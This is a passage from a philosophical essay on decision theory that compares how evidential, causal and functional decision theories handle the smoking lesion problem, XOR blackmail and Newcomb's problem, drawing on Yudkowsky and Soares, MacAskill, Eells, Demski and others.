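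This reading is consistent with every sentence of the story, but it removes the puzzle, because the agent's smoking is no longer evidence that *she* has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar objection in defense of the EDT agent, that she would have to be wrong about how the people around her make decisions.

To avoid this, someone could insist that the figures describe FDT agents who share the agent's tastes and information and whose bodies do what they decide. Leong's argument rules this out, and Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably agree. In the cosmic ray problem, they imagine telling an FDT agent that, as it happens, she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her. She will ignore the warning and take the $100, they write, "and you will be revealed to be a liar". Likewise, if someone tells a group of identical FDT agents that only the ones with the lesion smoke, they will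 all smoke and the statement will be false. But in the smoking lesion problem, Egan, like Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a correlation between smoking and cancer without specifying how the people who show it make decisions.

### Is there a fact about which function a brain computes?

The examples so far stipulate who follows which theory, so it has been easy to sort people by the function they run. The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that real brains can be sorted this way. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign. If the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.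 MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is correct, beyond the two physical objects and how people interpret their displays.

If he is right, FDT's recommendations may also be indeterminate, because an agent has to know which other things run her function before she can imagine them changing with it. He makes this point about the predictor in Newcomb's problem, but it applies equally to Leong's reference class, since there is no fact about which people must choose alike unless there is a fact about which people run the same function.

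The calculator example doesn't establish this by itself. Someone who knows how the foreign calculator works and sees 7336 on the ordinary one can be sure that the foreign one shows −7336, however she interprets the minus sign. Either way, both displays depend on the same sum, much as a scribe's notes depend on the calculator she copies from. MacAskill anticipates this reply and thinks the same problem affects any account of when one process depends on an algorithm that another runs.

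MacAskill has a stronger argument for that claim. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states can be matched with the algorithm's steps. There are usually many ways to match them, so a great many processes may each run many algorithms at once. He imagines that part of the US economy happens to match the algorithm that an FDT agent is running. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing whenever she imagined deciding differently.

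The smoking lesion would be troublesome if a tumour matched the agent's algorithm. A sufficiently contrived scheme could label the states of a growing tumour so that they counted as a computation that returns "smoke". If the agent accepted that scheme, she would have to imagine her cancer depending on her decision, and FDT would recommend not smoking.

The natural reply is that someone could construct such a scheme only by already knowing which tumours had grown and who had smoked, so it would be useless for predicting the next patient. A good model of the agent's reasoning can be used to predict what she will do in situations she has never faced. This difference is a reason to reject the scheme for the tumour while accepting that a predictor models her. It isn't a precise rule for deciding which schemes to allow, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer one. In a footnote, they remain agnostic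 about the "metaphysical status of computations" and say they speak of a shared function only to simplify the exposition. That avoids a commitment to abstract objects, but it doesn't help to decide whether two brains share a function.

Another commenter on MacAskill's post replied that FDT may not need an objective fact. Bayesians already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are subjective, and what would change if the agent's function returned something else could be subjective too. The commenter conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. On this view, an agent in the smoking lesion problem who doesn't regard her tumour as running her decision function should smoke, and nobody could show her to be mistaken about that. The same is true of an agent who does regard it that way and refrains.

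Leong's argument does not need functions. Suppose 10,000 people have the same tastes and information, and each reliably does what FDT recommends, however her brain arrives at it. If FDT recommends smoking to one of them, it recommends smoking to all of them, so they all smoke. The lesion therefore makes no difference to what they do, even if there is no fact about what their brains compute.

Schwarz doesn't raise MacAskill's objection, but he suggests a change to FDT that would avoid it. Instead of supposing something mathematically impossible about a function, the agent would suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Whether she is that kind of agent is an ordinary fact about her. It doesn't depend on which algorithm her brain runs, or even on whether she follows FDT.

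On this version, the lesion can influence smoking because it can influence what kind of agent someone is. But if the agent treated the supposition that she is the kind who smokes as evidence, she would again have an argument for refraining, since 90% of the people who choose to smoke in the Version B example have the lesion. To reach FDT's verdict, she has to make that supposition while keeping her chance of having the lesion at 50%. Since the lesion is one of the causes of her disposition, this requires cutting the arrow from the lesion to her disposition, just as a causal decision theorist cuts the arrow from the lesion to her act.

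## Can evidential decision theory recommend smoking without cutting the link?

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on what she knows and on the act she is considering, so she has no causal arrows to cut. If she knows only the Version B figures, her chance of having the lesion is 90% if she smokes and 10% if she refrains. That difference far outweighs the pleasure of smoking, so she refrains. Some people see nothing wrong with this, including a commenter on the LessWrong post *The Smoking Lesion* who would "simply accept" that one shouldn't smoke in this situation. Other defenders of EDT argue that the theory recommends smoking after all, once the agent conditions on everything she knows about herself.

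### The tickle defence

The 90% figure is right for a stranger who smokes. Someone deciding whether to smoke usually knows more about herself, including whether she wants to. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes a "tickle" as a reliable signal of the underlying state. If the agent's desire to smoke is such a signal, she has the bad news before she chooses.

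Let L stand for having the lesion, D for wanting to smoke, and S for smoking. By Bayes' theorem,

> P(L | S, D) = P(L | D) × P(S | L, D) / P(S | D)

Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by making them want to. Then, among people who want to smoke, those with the lesion smoke no more often than those without it. So P(S | L, D) equals P(S | D), the two cancel, and

> P(L | S, D) = P(L | D)

The same holds for refraining. Philosophers say the desire "screens off" the lesion from the act. Since smoking doesn't cause cancer, the agent's chance of cancer is also the same for both acts. Smoking is therefore better by $1,000, whatever that chance is.

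This derivation doesn't remove the lesion's influence. Take the earlier case in which 90% of the people with the lesion enjoy smoking and 10% of the people without it do, but let only 80% of those who enjoy it smoke. In a population of 10,000, half of them with the lesion, the numbers are:

| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoy smoking, lesion | 3,600 | 900 |
| Enjoy smoking, no lesion | 400 | 100 |
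| Don't enjoy it, lesion | 0 | 500 |
| Don't enjoy it, no lesion | 0 | 4,500 |

Among people with the lesion, 72% smoke, compared with 8% of everyone else. About 90% of smokers have the lesion, compared with only about 23% of non-smokers. But an agent who knows that she enjoys smoking can ignore the bottom two rows. In the top two, 90% of both smokers and non-smokers have the lesion. Her chance of cancer is the same either way, so she smokes.

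### Where the defence stops working

In the strict form of Version A, P(L | D) is 1, so the agent loses the ignorance that the problem requires, as she did in shminux's calculation. She keeps most of it in the looser version in the table.

Version B is harder for the defence. Everyone enjoys smoking there, so when an agent notices that she enjoys it, her chance of having the lesion stays at 50%. Among people who share her desire, those with the lesion still smoke more often, at 90% compared with 50% overall. By Bayes' theorem, her chance of having the lesion if she smokes is 0.5 × (0.9 / 0.5) = 90%, so she refrains.

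A defender of EDT can reply that something must carry the lesion's influence in Version B, perhaps a stronger craving or a habit of giving in. If the agent notices it, she can condition on it, and the derivation works as before. This reply fails in one of the cases from the previous section, where the lesion affects which decision theory people follow. If each person knows which theory she follows, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so the followers of EDT smoke along with everyone else, and the lesion has no effect on anyone's smoking.

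For evidential decision theory to recommend smoking, the agent's desires must also explain almost all of the lesion's influence on her choice. Suppose that among people who enjoy smoking, 80% of those with the lesion smoke and 79% of those without it do. The agent's chance of having the lesion is then 90.1% if she smokes and 89.6% if she refrains. That half-point difference costs her about $5,500 in expectation, which is more than smoking is worth to her, so evidential decision theory still recommends refraining.

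### Eells and the agent who is unsure what she wants

An agent who can't tell whether she wants to smoke has no tickle to condition on. Ellery Eells tried to extend the tickle defence to such agents. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he argues that maximising conditional expected utility prescribes the same acts as causal decision theory, in the supposed counterexamples and in general.

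His argument assumes that a common cause can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best, and that she believes this about herself. The proposition that describes her beliefs and desires is then a "metatickle", and it screens off the lesion as an ordinary tickle would. By the time she acts, she needs to know what she believes and wants, but she doesn't need to feel a special sensation.

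She can get this knowledge by deliberating. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes the process Eells had in mind. The agent calculates how desirable each act is and begins to lean towards one of them. She treats that leaning as new evidence and recalculates, repeating this until nothing changes. By then, according to Eells, her acts no longer give her evidence about anything she thinks they don't cause.

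Huttegger finds this treatment of deliberation "somewhat cavalier". Eells doesn't make clear whether the beliefs and desires in the metatickle are the ones the agent starts with or ones she acquires while deliberating. Huttegger adds that Brian Skyrms found a more basic problem: this kind of deliberation doesn't reliably make the two theories agree, even if one grants the assumptions.

Version B shows one way Eells's argument can fail. The agent's first calculation favours refraining, so she becomes more confident that she will refrain, and the probability she gives to having the lesion falls towards 10%. But she may still think that smoking *would* indicate a 90% chance of having it. If so, her next calculation favours refraining by the same $783,000, and she settles on it. For Eells to be right, deliberation must change what she thinks smoking would indicate, not just how likely she thinks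 she is to smoke. In Huttegger's models, evidential and causal decision theory come to agree unless the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decision. This exception presumably covers someone who fears that a craving will override her decision.

Sobel grants Eells the whole process but still objects to its result. In his example, someone at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for her to notice, when and only when there is some left. She is suggestible, so she is nearly sure that she will go for popcorn only if the signal influences her. Going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going.

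More deliberation makes this worse, because the more she expects to go, the surer she becomes that there is popcorn. By the end, going may give her no further evidence, but only because she has already convinced herself that there is popcorn. She then walks to the counter even though she had every reason to think it was empty.

The same thing could happen to a smoker, who might convince herself while deliberating that she has the lesion. This would do her no harm, because smoking is $1,000 better whether or not she has the lesion. Sobel accepts that Eells's conclusion follows in problems like this, if deliberation does remove the misleading evidence. His example counts against the claim that EDT gives the right answer in general.

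### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, also thought that an agent's choice should reflect her beliefs at the end of deliberation. For a time he added a ratifiability test to his theory. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is "optimal if chosen". The agent supposes she has finally decided on an act and asks whether performing it would still look at least as good as doing something else. Sobel quotes Jeffrey's slogan for the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

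The test requires a distinction between deciding and acting, since the agent has to imagine deciding to smoke and then not smoking. Suppose that in Version B 90% of those who decide to smoke have the lesion, and 10% of those who decide to refrain. Suppose also that people occasionally fail to do what they decided, for reasons unrelated to the lesion. Once the agent has supposed a decision, the act itself tells her nothing more, and the expected utilities are:

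| | Then smokes | Then refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to smoke | $109,000 | $108,000 |
| Decides to refrain | $893,000 | $892,000 |

Whichever option she has decided on, she would prefer to smoke, so smoking is ratifiable and refraining is not. Her decision remains strong evidence about the lesion, as it should if the lesion influences decisions. But the test compares entries within a row, so that evidence doesn't count in favour of refraining. This is close to what a causal decision theorist does, but Jeffrey could define it using only conditional probabilities.

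The answer depends on why people fail to carry out their decisions. Jeffrey changed his mind because of a prisoner's dilemma that Bas van Fraassen suggested to him, in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess is likely to stop the other too. Failing to confess would then be a sign that the other prisoner had also failed, so confessing isn't ratifiable, although Jeffrey was sure that it was the right choice. Sobel considers this implausible, because a prisoner who might have a stroke on the way to confessing would hardly expect the other to have one at the same moment. His own popcorn example produces the same effect more naturally, since the hidden signal could undo a decision to stay seated.

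A lesion can do this too. In the previous section, a craving overrode the decision to refrain in 40% of the people with the lesion and in nobody else. An agent who has decided to refrain must therefore conclude that if she smokes anyway, she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $11,000 to her and refraining $622,500, so refraining is ratifiable. Smoking is also ratifiable, as long as the failures of people who decide to smoke are accidental. She therefore needs another rule to choose between the two acts.

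In other problems, no act passes the test. If Death can predict where an agent will go, then once she has decided on Aleppo she would rather be in Damascus, and vice versa. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give such cases as their main reason for distrusting the test.

### False statistics

Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion treats EDT unfairly even without these refinements. Eve, the EDT agent in their examples, doesn't smoke because most smokers have the lesion. But if she lives among people who follow EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking can't correlate with the lesion and the probabilities she starts with are inaccurate. They could be accurate only if she lived among people who decide differently from her and didn't know that they do.

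Eve can't evaluate smoking if she is certain that nobody like her smokes, because she can't condition on something with probability zero. Suppose instead that 1% of people smoke by accident, whether or not they have the lesion. Half of these smokers have the lesion, and so do half of everyone else. Eve then values smoking at $501,000 and refraining at $500,000, so she should smoke. If everyone does the same, smoking still isn't evidence of the lesion and is still the better choice. True statistics are therefore enough to make EDT recommend smoking in this population, even without a tickle. But this is also the situation Leong complained about, in which everyone smokes and the lesion makes no difference.

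The complaint about false statistics doesn't apply to every kind of lesion. If cravings override 40% of the decisions to refrain among people with the lesion, a population of EDT agents who all decide to refrain will still contain smokers, all of whom have the lesion. These statistics are true, and if Eve conditions on the *act* of smoking, she will be as frightened by them as the EDT agent in the cosmic ray problem is of her ray. She would do better to condition on her *decision*, which is not evidence about the lesion here, and she would then decide to smoke. A defender of EDT could reasonably insist that only her decisions are up to her.

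In *tobytrem's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, one participant extends the complaint to followers of causal decision theory (CDT), who always smoke in this problem. The participant concludes that the smoking lesion can't fairly test any decision procedure that the lesion can't influence. This seems right about the story, but it affects the two theories differently, because the CDT agent would smoke whether or not the figures applied to her, while Eve refrains only because she thinks they do.

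Yudkowsky and Soares say they discuss the smoking lesion problem only for its historical significance, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. In their view, CDT and functional decision theory (FDT) handle the problem well despite its faults, while a defender of EDT can use the tickle defence and "rightfully claim abuse".

### Demski's smoking robots

Abram Demski agreed that the original problem was faulty and tried to repair it. His 2017 post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (a "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument) introduced the robots and the hunter who destroys the ones that love smoking. The robots can't tell whether they love smoking, so they have no tickle. In Demski's own version, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking, a robot of the other type loses 1 by smoking, and any robot that is destroyed loses 100.

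All the robots follow EDT, and each occasionally tries an act at random. Demski works out their behavior by ruling out the simplest possibilities. If smoke-lovers smoked only at random, smoking would not be a sign of destruction, so they would start smoking deliberately. If they all smoked deliberately, smoking would be a near-certain sign of destruction, so they would stop. They therefore end up smoking slightly more often than they would at random, just enough to make smoking and not smoking look equally good.

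A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others. About 60% of the robots that smoke are then smoke-lovers, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. About half of the robots that don't smoke are smoke-lovers, so not smoking is also worth −50. The equilibrium changes if more than 90% of the robots are smoke-lovers. At 95%, smoke-lovers smoke about 53% of the time by the formula.

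With equal numbers, smoke-lovers almost always give up a pleasure worth 10 to them, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Smoke-lovers that followed CDT would smoke. The robots' statistics are true, so EDT's defenders can't object to them. Letting a robot choose a policy when it is first built doesn't help either, because it knows no less then than it does later. Demski concluded that this case seemed to require CDT.

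In the repaired problem, type still influences choice, but the influence can only be small. With the smoking lesion's payoffs, if half the population has the lesion and 1% of the people without it smoke by accident, only about 1.004% of the people with the lesion can smoke before the link becomes strong enough to make them refrain. Smokers would then get cancer at a rate of about 50.1%, compared with 50% for everyone else, so nobody would have noticed a connection.

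Some commenters replying to Demski question whether the case favours CDT. One devised the variant, described earlier, in which a smoke-lover benefits from smoking only if the hunter then destroys it, and under CDT it refrains. Under EDT, the smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would deliberately smoke, so if it smokes it will be destroyed and gain 10. It therefore smokes and does better than it would under CDT. Not knowing one's own preferences can thus lead to mistakes under either theory.

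Demski called this an "excellent example" and suggested a rule to handle both cases. For each act, the robot would work out what the act indicates about its type, hold that fixed, and calculate how much better the act is than the alternative. The commenter showed that this didn't work in the new case. Smoking gains 10, but not smoking gains 90 − 100r, where r is the chance that a robot that doesn't smoke is a smoke-lover. That is more than 10 whenever r is below 80%. Demski conceded the point and noted that his suggestion was similar to Jeffrey's test.

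The same commenter scores each possibility using the preferences the agent would have in it, which breaks the link here as it did for Fiona. In Demski's original case, smoking would add 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 for every robot, whatever its type, so they would all smoke.

Another commenter looked for a case that didn't depend on such a strange design. An agent can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The chance of success starts at 50%, and the agent can give up 10 to run a calculation that will move it to 1% or 99%. The commenter argued that an EDT agent that normally runs the calculation would be tempted to skip it and attempt the mission, because it would treat the attempt as evidence that the calculation had come out well. Demski replied that the agent knows it hasn't run the calculation, and EDT requires it to condition on that. The commenter later accepted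 that the example rested on a mistake. The commenter had also held that EDT and CDT agree for any agent with access to its internal states just before it decides, a view similar to Eells's earlier claim. Demski thought this plausible but not obvious.

### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to replace the smoking lesion with a problem that EDT would still get wrong despite the agent's self-knowledge. They chose XOR blackmail, in which an honest predictor sends a letter only to people who have no termites and will pay him, or who have termites and won't pay.

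An EDT agent who has received the letter would rather lose $1,000 by paying than $1,000,000 to termites, so she pays. Suppose she now learns everything about her beliefs and desires. Whatever they are, given the letter, she still has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. Nothing she learns about herself can screen off the termites from her act, because the connection comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters and not from her psychology.

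Paying is a bad policy all the same. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites, and compare 10,000 owners who would pay with 10,000 who would refuse:

| | Owners who would pay | Owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Letters received | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Recipients with termites | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total paid to the predictor | $9,000,000 | $0 |

The owners who would pay have just as many termites and are $9,000,000 poorer. But they look far better off among owners who receive letters, and an EDT agent who has received a letter considers only that group.

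Ratifiability doesn't help either, since the agent pays even if she knows that she will pay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop her is to make her certain that she won't pay, so that she can't condition on paying. They describe the metatickle defence and ratifiability similarly, as ways of pushing the probability of one act to zero. They agree with the philosopher James Joyce that EDT can't be the correct theory if someone else has to identify the best act and then convince the agent that she will choose it.

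CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, and both hold the termites fixed when they imagine paying. The CDT agent imagines that the letter would still have come to a house with termites, which would make the honest predictor wrong. The FDT agent imagines that if the house had termites, no letter would have come.

An evidentialist can reply that the agent should choose a policy at the outset, before the letter arrives, and keep to it. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski points out that this "updateless" version of EDT solves the problem. It changes the theory, since ordinary EDT tells the agent to use all her evidence, including the letter. But Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly object to choosing policies in itself, because they say in a footnote that agents also do this in their preferred version of FDT.

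Evidentialists can also dispute the usual charge, which goes back to David Lewis, that EDT recommends behaving like an ostrich that avoids bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein report a reply by Arif Ahmed, who distinguishes several meanings of the charge. In the sense he favours, an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that made everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend this.

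Isaacs and Levinstein accept this and still think that EDT mismanages the news. Their case needs no exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is 90% likely to be red after tails and 90% likely to be green after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He knows that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

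He now sees red. If he isn't someone who pays, his chance of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red either because he rigged it after a genuine red or because it came up red after an earlier green. His chance of torture is then between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, although his dollar only makes the light less informative.

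The argument is open to dispute because it depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round it is. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one view of such cases, paying wouldn't lower his chance of torture. They also think a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict here, though it doesn't in XOR blackmail.

Whatever these cases show about EDT, they can't replace the smoking lesion in Leong's argument. Termites only help to determine who receives a letter. They don't make anyone more or less inclined to pay, as the lesion does with smoking, so the question of whether that influence can survive among agents who reason alike doesn't arise. Someone who follows Yudkowsky and Soares's advice and drops the confused smoking lesion story also loses that question.

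### How much of the story EDT keeps

A causal decision theorist who cuts the arrow into smoking removes the lesion's effect on the choice from her calculation, and Leong's missing hormones contradict the story outright. An evidential decision theorist who uses the tickle defence believes that the lesion makes people smoke, and she still uses that belief when she compares her options. In this respect EDT keeps more of the problem than those accounts do. Its advantage over the older causal theory of Lewis and Skyrms is smaller, because that theory also leaves the link in place. Their agent disregards what her smoking would indicate, while the evidential agent takes it into account but learns nothing from it that she hasn't already learned from her desire.

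But the story may not tell her how the lesion influences her. If it works through a desire she can recognise, as Yudkowsky and Soares's wording suggests, EDT can recommend smoking with the link intact. Egan's Susan can't assume this, because nothing in her story connects her liking for cigarettes to the condition that causes cancer. If the lesion influences her in a way she can't detect, and the statistics apply to people like her, EDT recommends that she refrain. That recommendation preserves the link and assumes nothing she doesn't know, but most philosophers think it is wrong.

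## Why smoke here but take one box in Newcomb's problem?

An agent who follows EDT refrains from smoking in Version B and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent who follows CDT smokes and takes both boxes. Yudkowsky, Soares and shminux want the agent to smoke but take one box, so they need a difference between the two problems that neither EDT nor CDT captures.

Leong's simplified version makes the two problems easier to compare. In it, everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, nobody without it does either, and Newcomb's predictor is never wrong. Anyone who smokes or takes both boxes then has a small gain and a big loss, while anyone who refrains or takes one box has neither.

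### Two lists of worlds

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is trivial, according to shminux, because "there is no possible world where a two-boxer wins". In *Decisions are not about changing the world* he counts only two worlds, one where the agent takes one box and wins and one where she takes both and loses. With a perfect lesion, there is likewise no possible world where a smoker escapes cancer. The payoffs match as well:

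| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Utility | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, which is full | Refrains, no cancer | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Takes both boxes, opaque one empty | Smokes, cancer | $1,000 | Yes |
| Takes both boxes, opaque one full | Smokes, no cancer | $1,001,000 | No |
| Takes one box, which is empty | Refrains, cancer | $0 | No |

Refraining therefore comes out $999,000 ahead in the count, the same margin as taking one box. Whether people without the lesion would enjoy smoking makes no difference, since none of them smoke.

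Neither of the ways shminux reached "smoke" works here. His original table favors smoking only because it omits the million for surviving without the lesion. If the agent counts only the worlds with the lesion, a perfect lesion leaves just the one in which she smokes, so she has nothing to compare it with.

A world counter could accept the result and refrain from smoking when the correlation is perfect, but should then refrain in the ordinary problem too, where the correlation is imperfect. Shminux doesn't think that one-boxing requires a perfect predictor, since a predictor who occasionally errs only adds some improbable worlds. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get cancer, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking is worth $11,000. In both problems, one-boxing or refraining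 is worth more as long as it raises the chance of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points, because the agent gives up only $1,000.

He might reply that an exception is possible even after a perfect record. In the discussion under *The Smoking Lesion*, one participant joked that an agent could be the first to break the correlation, by refraining and getting cancer anyway. Another answered that a two-boxer could also be the first to outguess the predictor and get both the million and the thousand. The answer is fair, because Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, also presents the predictor's reliability as a track record.

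The natural way to distinguish the two lists is to explain why each leaves out some worlds. The predictor responds to how the agent reasons, and the lesion doesn't. But shminux can't give this explanation, because he treats causal structure as irrelevant. By the standard he applied to the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, he should also discard the statement that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

Shminux's position is more awkward when both boxes are transparent. In this variant, the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Shminux regards the word "transparent" as superfluous and counts the same worlds as before, so he favours taking one box even when the agent can see the million. The counterpart in the smoking lesion problem is an infallible scan. Suppose it shows that an agent who would enjoy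 smoking does not have the lesion. The list of worlds still contains no healthy smoker, so by the same count she should refrain, although she already knows that she is healthy.

EDT doesn't have this consequence. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that an EDT agent who sees two full boxes takes both. She would also smoke after a clean scan, as long as she assigned some probability to smoking in that situation.

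### One model with two sets of labels

Gibbard and Harper's argument that a rational agent must treat the problems alike rests on their common structure. A process that the agent's act doesn't affect determines whether she gets $1,000,000, and she then chooses whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares show how close the match is by building a model of Newcomb's problem for Eve, their EDT agent, and turning it into a model of the smoking lesion by changing only the labels:

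| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Predisposition: one-boxer or two-boxer | Lesion: absent or present |
| Predictor: accurate or inaccurate | Luck: unlucky or lucky |
| Prediction: one box or two | Cancer: no or yes |
| Opaque box: full or empty | Agent: alive or dead |
| Act: take one box or both | Act: refrain or smoke |

The labels for luck make sense only for people with the lesion. In this model, an "unlucky" person without the lesion is one of the 99% who stay healthy.

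The model is also closer to Leong's version of the lesion problem than the original story is. Eve's predisposition always matches her act, so after the change of labels every smoker has the lesion and nobody else does. The only uncertain link is the one between the lesion and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their results would still hold if predisposition and act matched less closely. Eve values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box. Carl's causal model carries over in the same way.

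None of this settles which pair of acts is right. James Joyce and other causal decision theorists argue that refraining from smoking is clearly irrational, so by analogy one-boxing is too, and that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. A participant in the discussion of *The Smoking Lesion* argued the reverse, starting from the premise that one-boxing wins: "If you want to win, you one-box, and you don't smoke."

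Someone else in that discussion thought the cases differed because Newcomb's predictor responds to a disposition to two-box, whereas a disposition to smoke is harmless in itself and merely shares a cause with cancer. The first participant replied that the predictor responded to a former disposition, which is only correlated with the agent's present one. She can't change that former disposition now, any more than she can change whether she has the lesion. The other participant conceded that if the cases were equivalent, he would be more confident in two-boxing, since he found the right choice much more obvious in the lesion case.

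### What the predictor's model contributes

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the change of labels works for Eve and Carl, but they deny that it works for Fiona, their FDT agent. In her graph of Newcomb's problem, the output of her decision function replaces the predisposition. One arrow runs from it to her act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in the box. The probability that the box is full becomes 99% when she sets the output to "one box" and 1% when she sets it to "both boxes". She therefore compares expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000.

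The same graph would describe the smoking lesion only if the output of her decision function replaced the lesion and had an arrow to cancer. But nothing she could conclude would explain why her artery is damaged, so Yudkowsky and Soares leave out that arrow, and she smokes.

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure because the predictor works from a representation of the agent, such as a mental model, a set of notes or a computer simulation. An accurate representation gives the same answer as the agent's own reasoning. Errors in the representation weaken the dependence but don't remove it.

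The predictor might not have to simulate the agent. A participant in the same forum discussion pointed out that one can prove, without working out any primes, that a program which counts the first 10,000 primes will stop at 10,000. FDT can allow for this, because a correct proof about what Fiona's function returns depends on the function just as a simulation does.

A common objection is that once Fiona is nearly certain she will take one box, she should also be nearly certain that the box is full, and should then take both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she asks what would be true if her function returned "both boxes". A good predictor would have predicted that output, so the box would probably be empty. She has no similar reason to suppose that her artery would be different if she smoked.

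One way to distinguish the two problems is to ask whether each correlation would survive if the agent's function returned something else. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would have made a different prediction and would still be right 99% of the time. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion would be unaffected, and the correlation between lesion and act would change. This fits Leong's view that the link from brain to decision is tighter than the link from lesion to brain, but it explains the difference by what depends on the agent's reasoning, not by how easily a reader can imagine a link broken.

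Shminux asked why Leong's complaint wouldn't apply equally to Newcomb's problem. The reason is that Newcomb's problem can describe a population of agents who all choose alike, while the smoking lesion can't unless the lesion makes them differ in some way. Suppose there are 10,000 identical FDT agents. In Newcomb's problem they all take one box, and a predictor with 99% accuracy is right about 9,900 of them, which fits the problem's description. But if half of them have Leong's perfect lesion, the smoking lesion problem requires 5,000 to smoke and 5,000 to refrain, which identical agents cannot do.

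### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky proposed a test in 2010 that separates the problems without assuming FDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's presentation, a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. One would force her to take a single box, starting before the predictor makes the prediction. The other would force her not to smoke, starting before the cancer spreads. Citing a 2004 paper by Burgess, they say she would eagerly accept the commitment to take one box and reject the commitment not to smoke.

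Suppose she will take both boxes unless she commits to taking one, and she expects the predictor to be right 99% of the time. She expects $11,000 without the commitment and $990,000 with it, so she would pay up to $979,000 to be bound. A commitment not to smoke wouldn't change her chance of cancer and would deprive her of a pleasure worth $1,000 to her, so she wouldn't accept it even for free.

Committing to take one box before the prediction gives the predictor something different to predict, whereas committing to refuse cigarettes, even in childhood, doesn't prevent a lesion. Timing therefore doesn't explain the difference, although the smoking commitment may come long after the lesion has formed. The test shows that the two problems differ even by CDT's standards, which undermines the claim that they are the same in every way that matters to a decision.

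It doesn't show that an agent who has made no commitment should take one box. Once the prediction has been made, a CDT agent gains nothing by binding herself, so she takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had committed to it. They report that Burgess and Joyce reject this premise and accept that a rational agent's plans may be inconsistent over time.

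The test also depends on valuing a commitment for what it *causes*. An evidential decision theorist could welcome the commitment not to smoke. In the perfect version, everyone who keeps it is free of the lesion, so learning that she had bound herself would be excellent news. The two offers look alike to her, as the original problems did.

### Predictors who go by statistics

FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor makes her predictions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like their decision function. The predictor might rely on the agent's nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English both. She might know how the agent has acted before, or might have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, expecting the agent to find it hard to leave behind. On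 the most natural reading, FDT treats these links between prediction and choice as mere statistical correlations, so it recommends taking both boxes. A predictor only has to do somewhat better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was part of the case for FDT.

In the Scottish example, suppose that half the participants are Scottish, that 70% of Scots and 30% of English people take one box, and that the predictor fills the box for every Scot and nobody else. She is right 70% of the time. Someone who follows EDT and knows only that success rate values taking one box at $700,000 and taking both at $301,000.

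But suppose she knows the rule and knows that she is Scottish. Then the box is certainly full, and even EDT recommends taking both. Her nationality plays the same role as the desire to smoke in the tickle defence. Taking both boxes seems much less strange here than it does with a predictor who has studied her mind. The precommitment test gives the same result, since promising to take one box doesn't change anyone's nationality.

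The objection is stronger if the agent doesn't know the predictor's method, though FDT has a good answer there too. Let m be the probability that the predictor has accurately modelled her decision function. With probability 1 − m, the contents of the box don't depend on her reasoning. Taking one box therefore raises her expected winnings by about m × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so an FDT agent should take one box as long as m is more than about 0.1%. She would two-box only if she were almost sure that the predictor relied on something like nationality.

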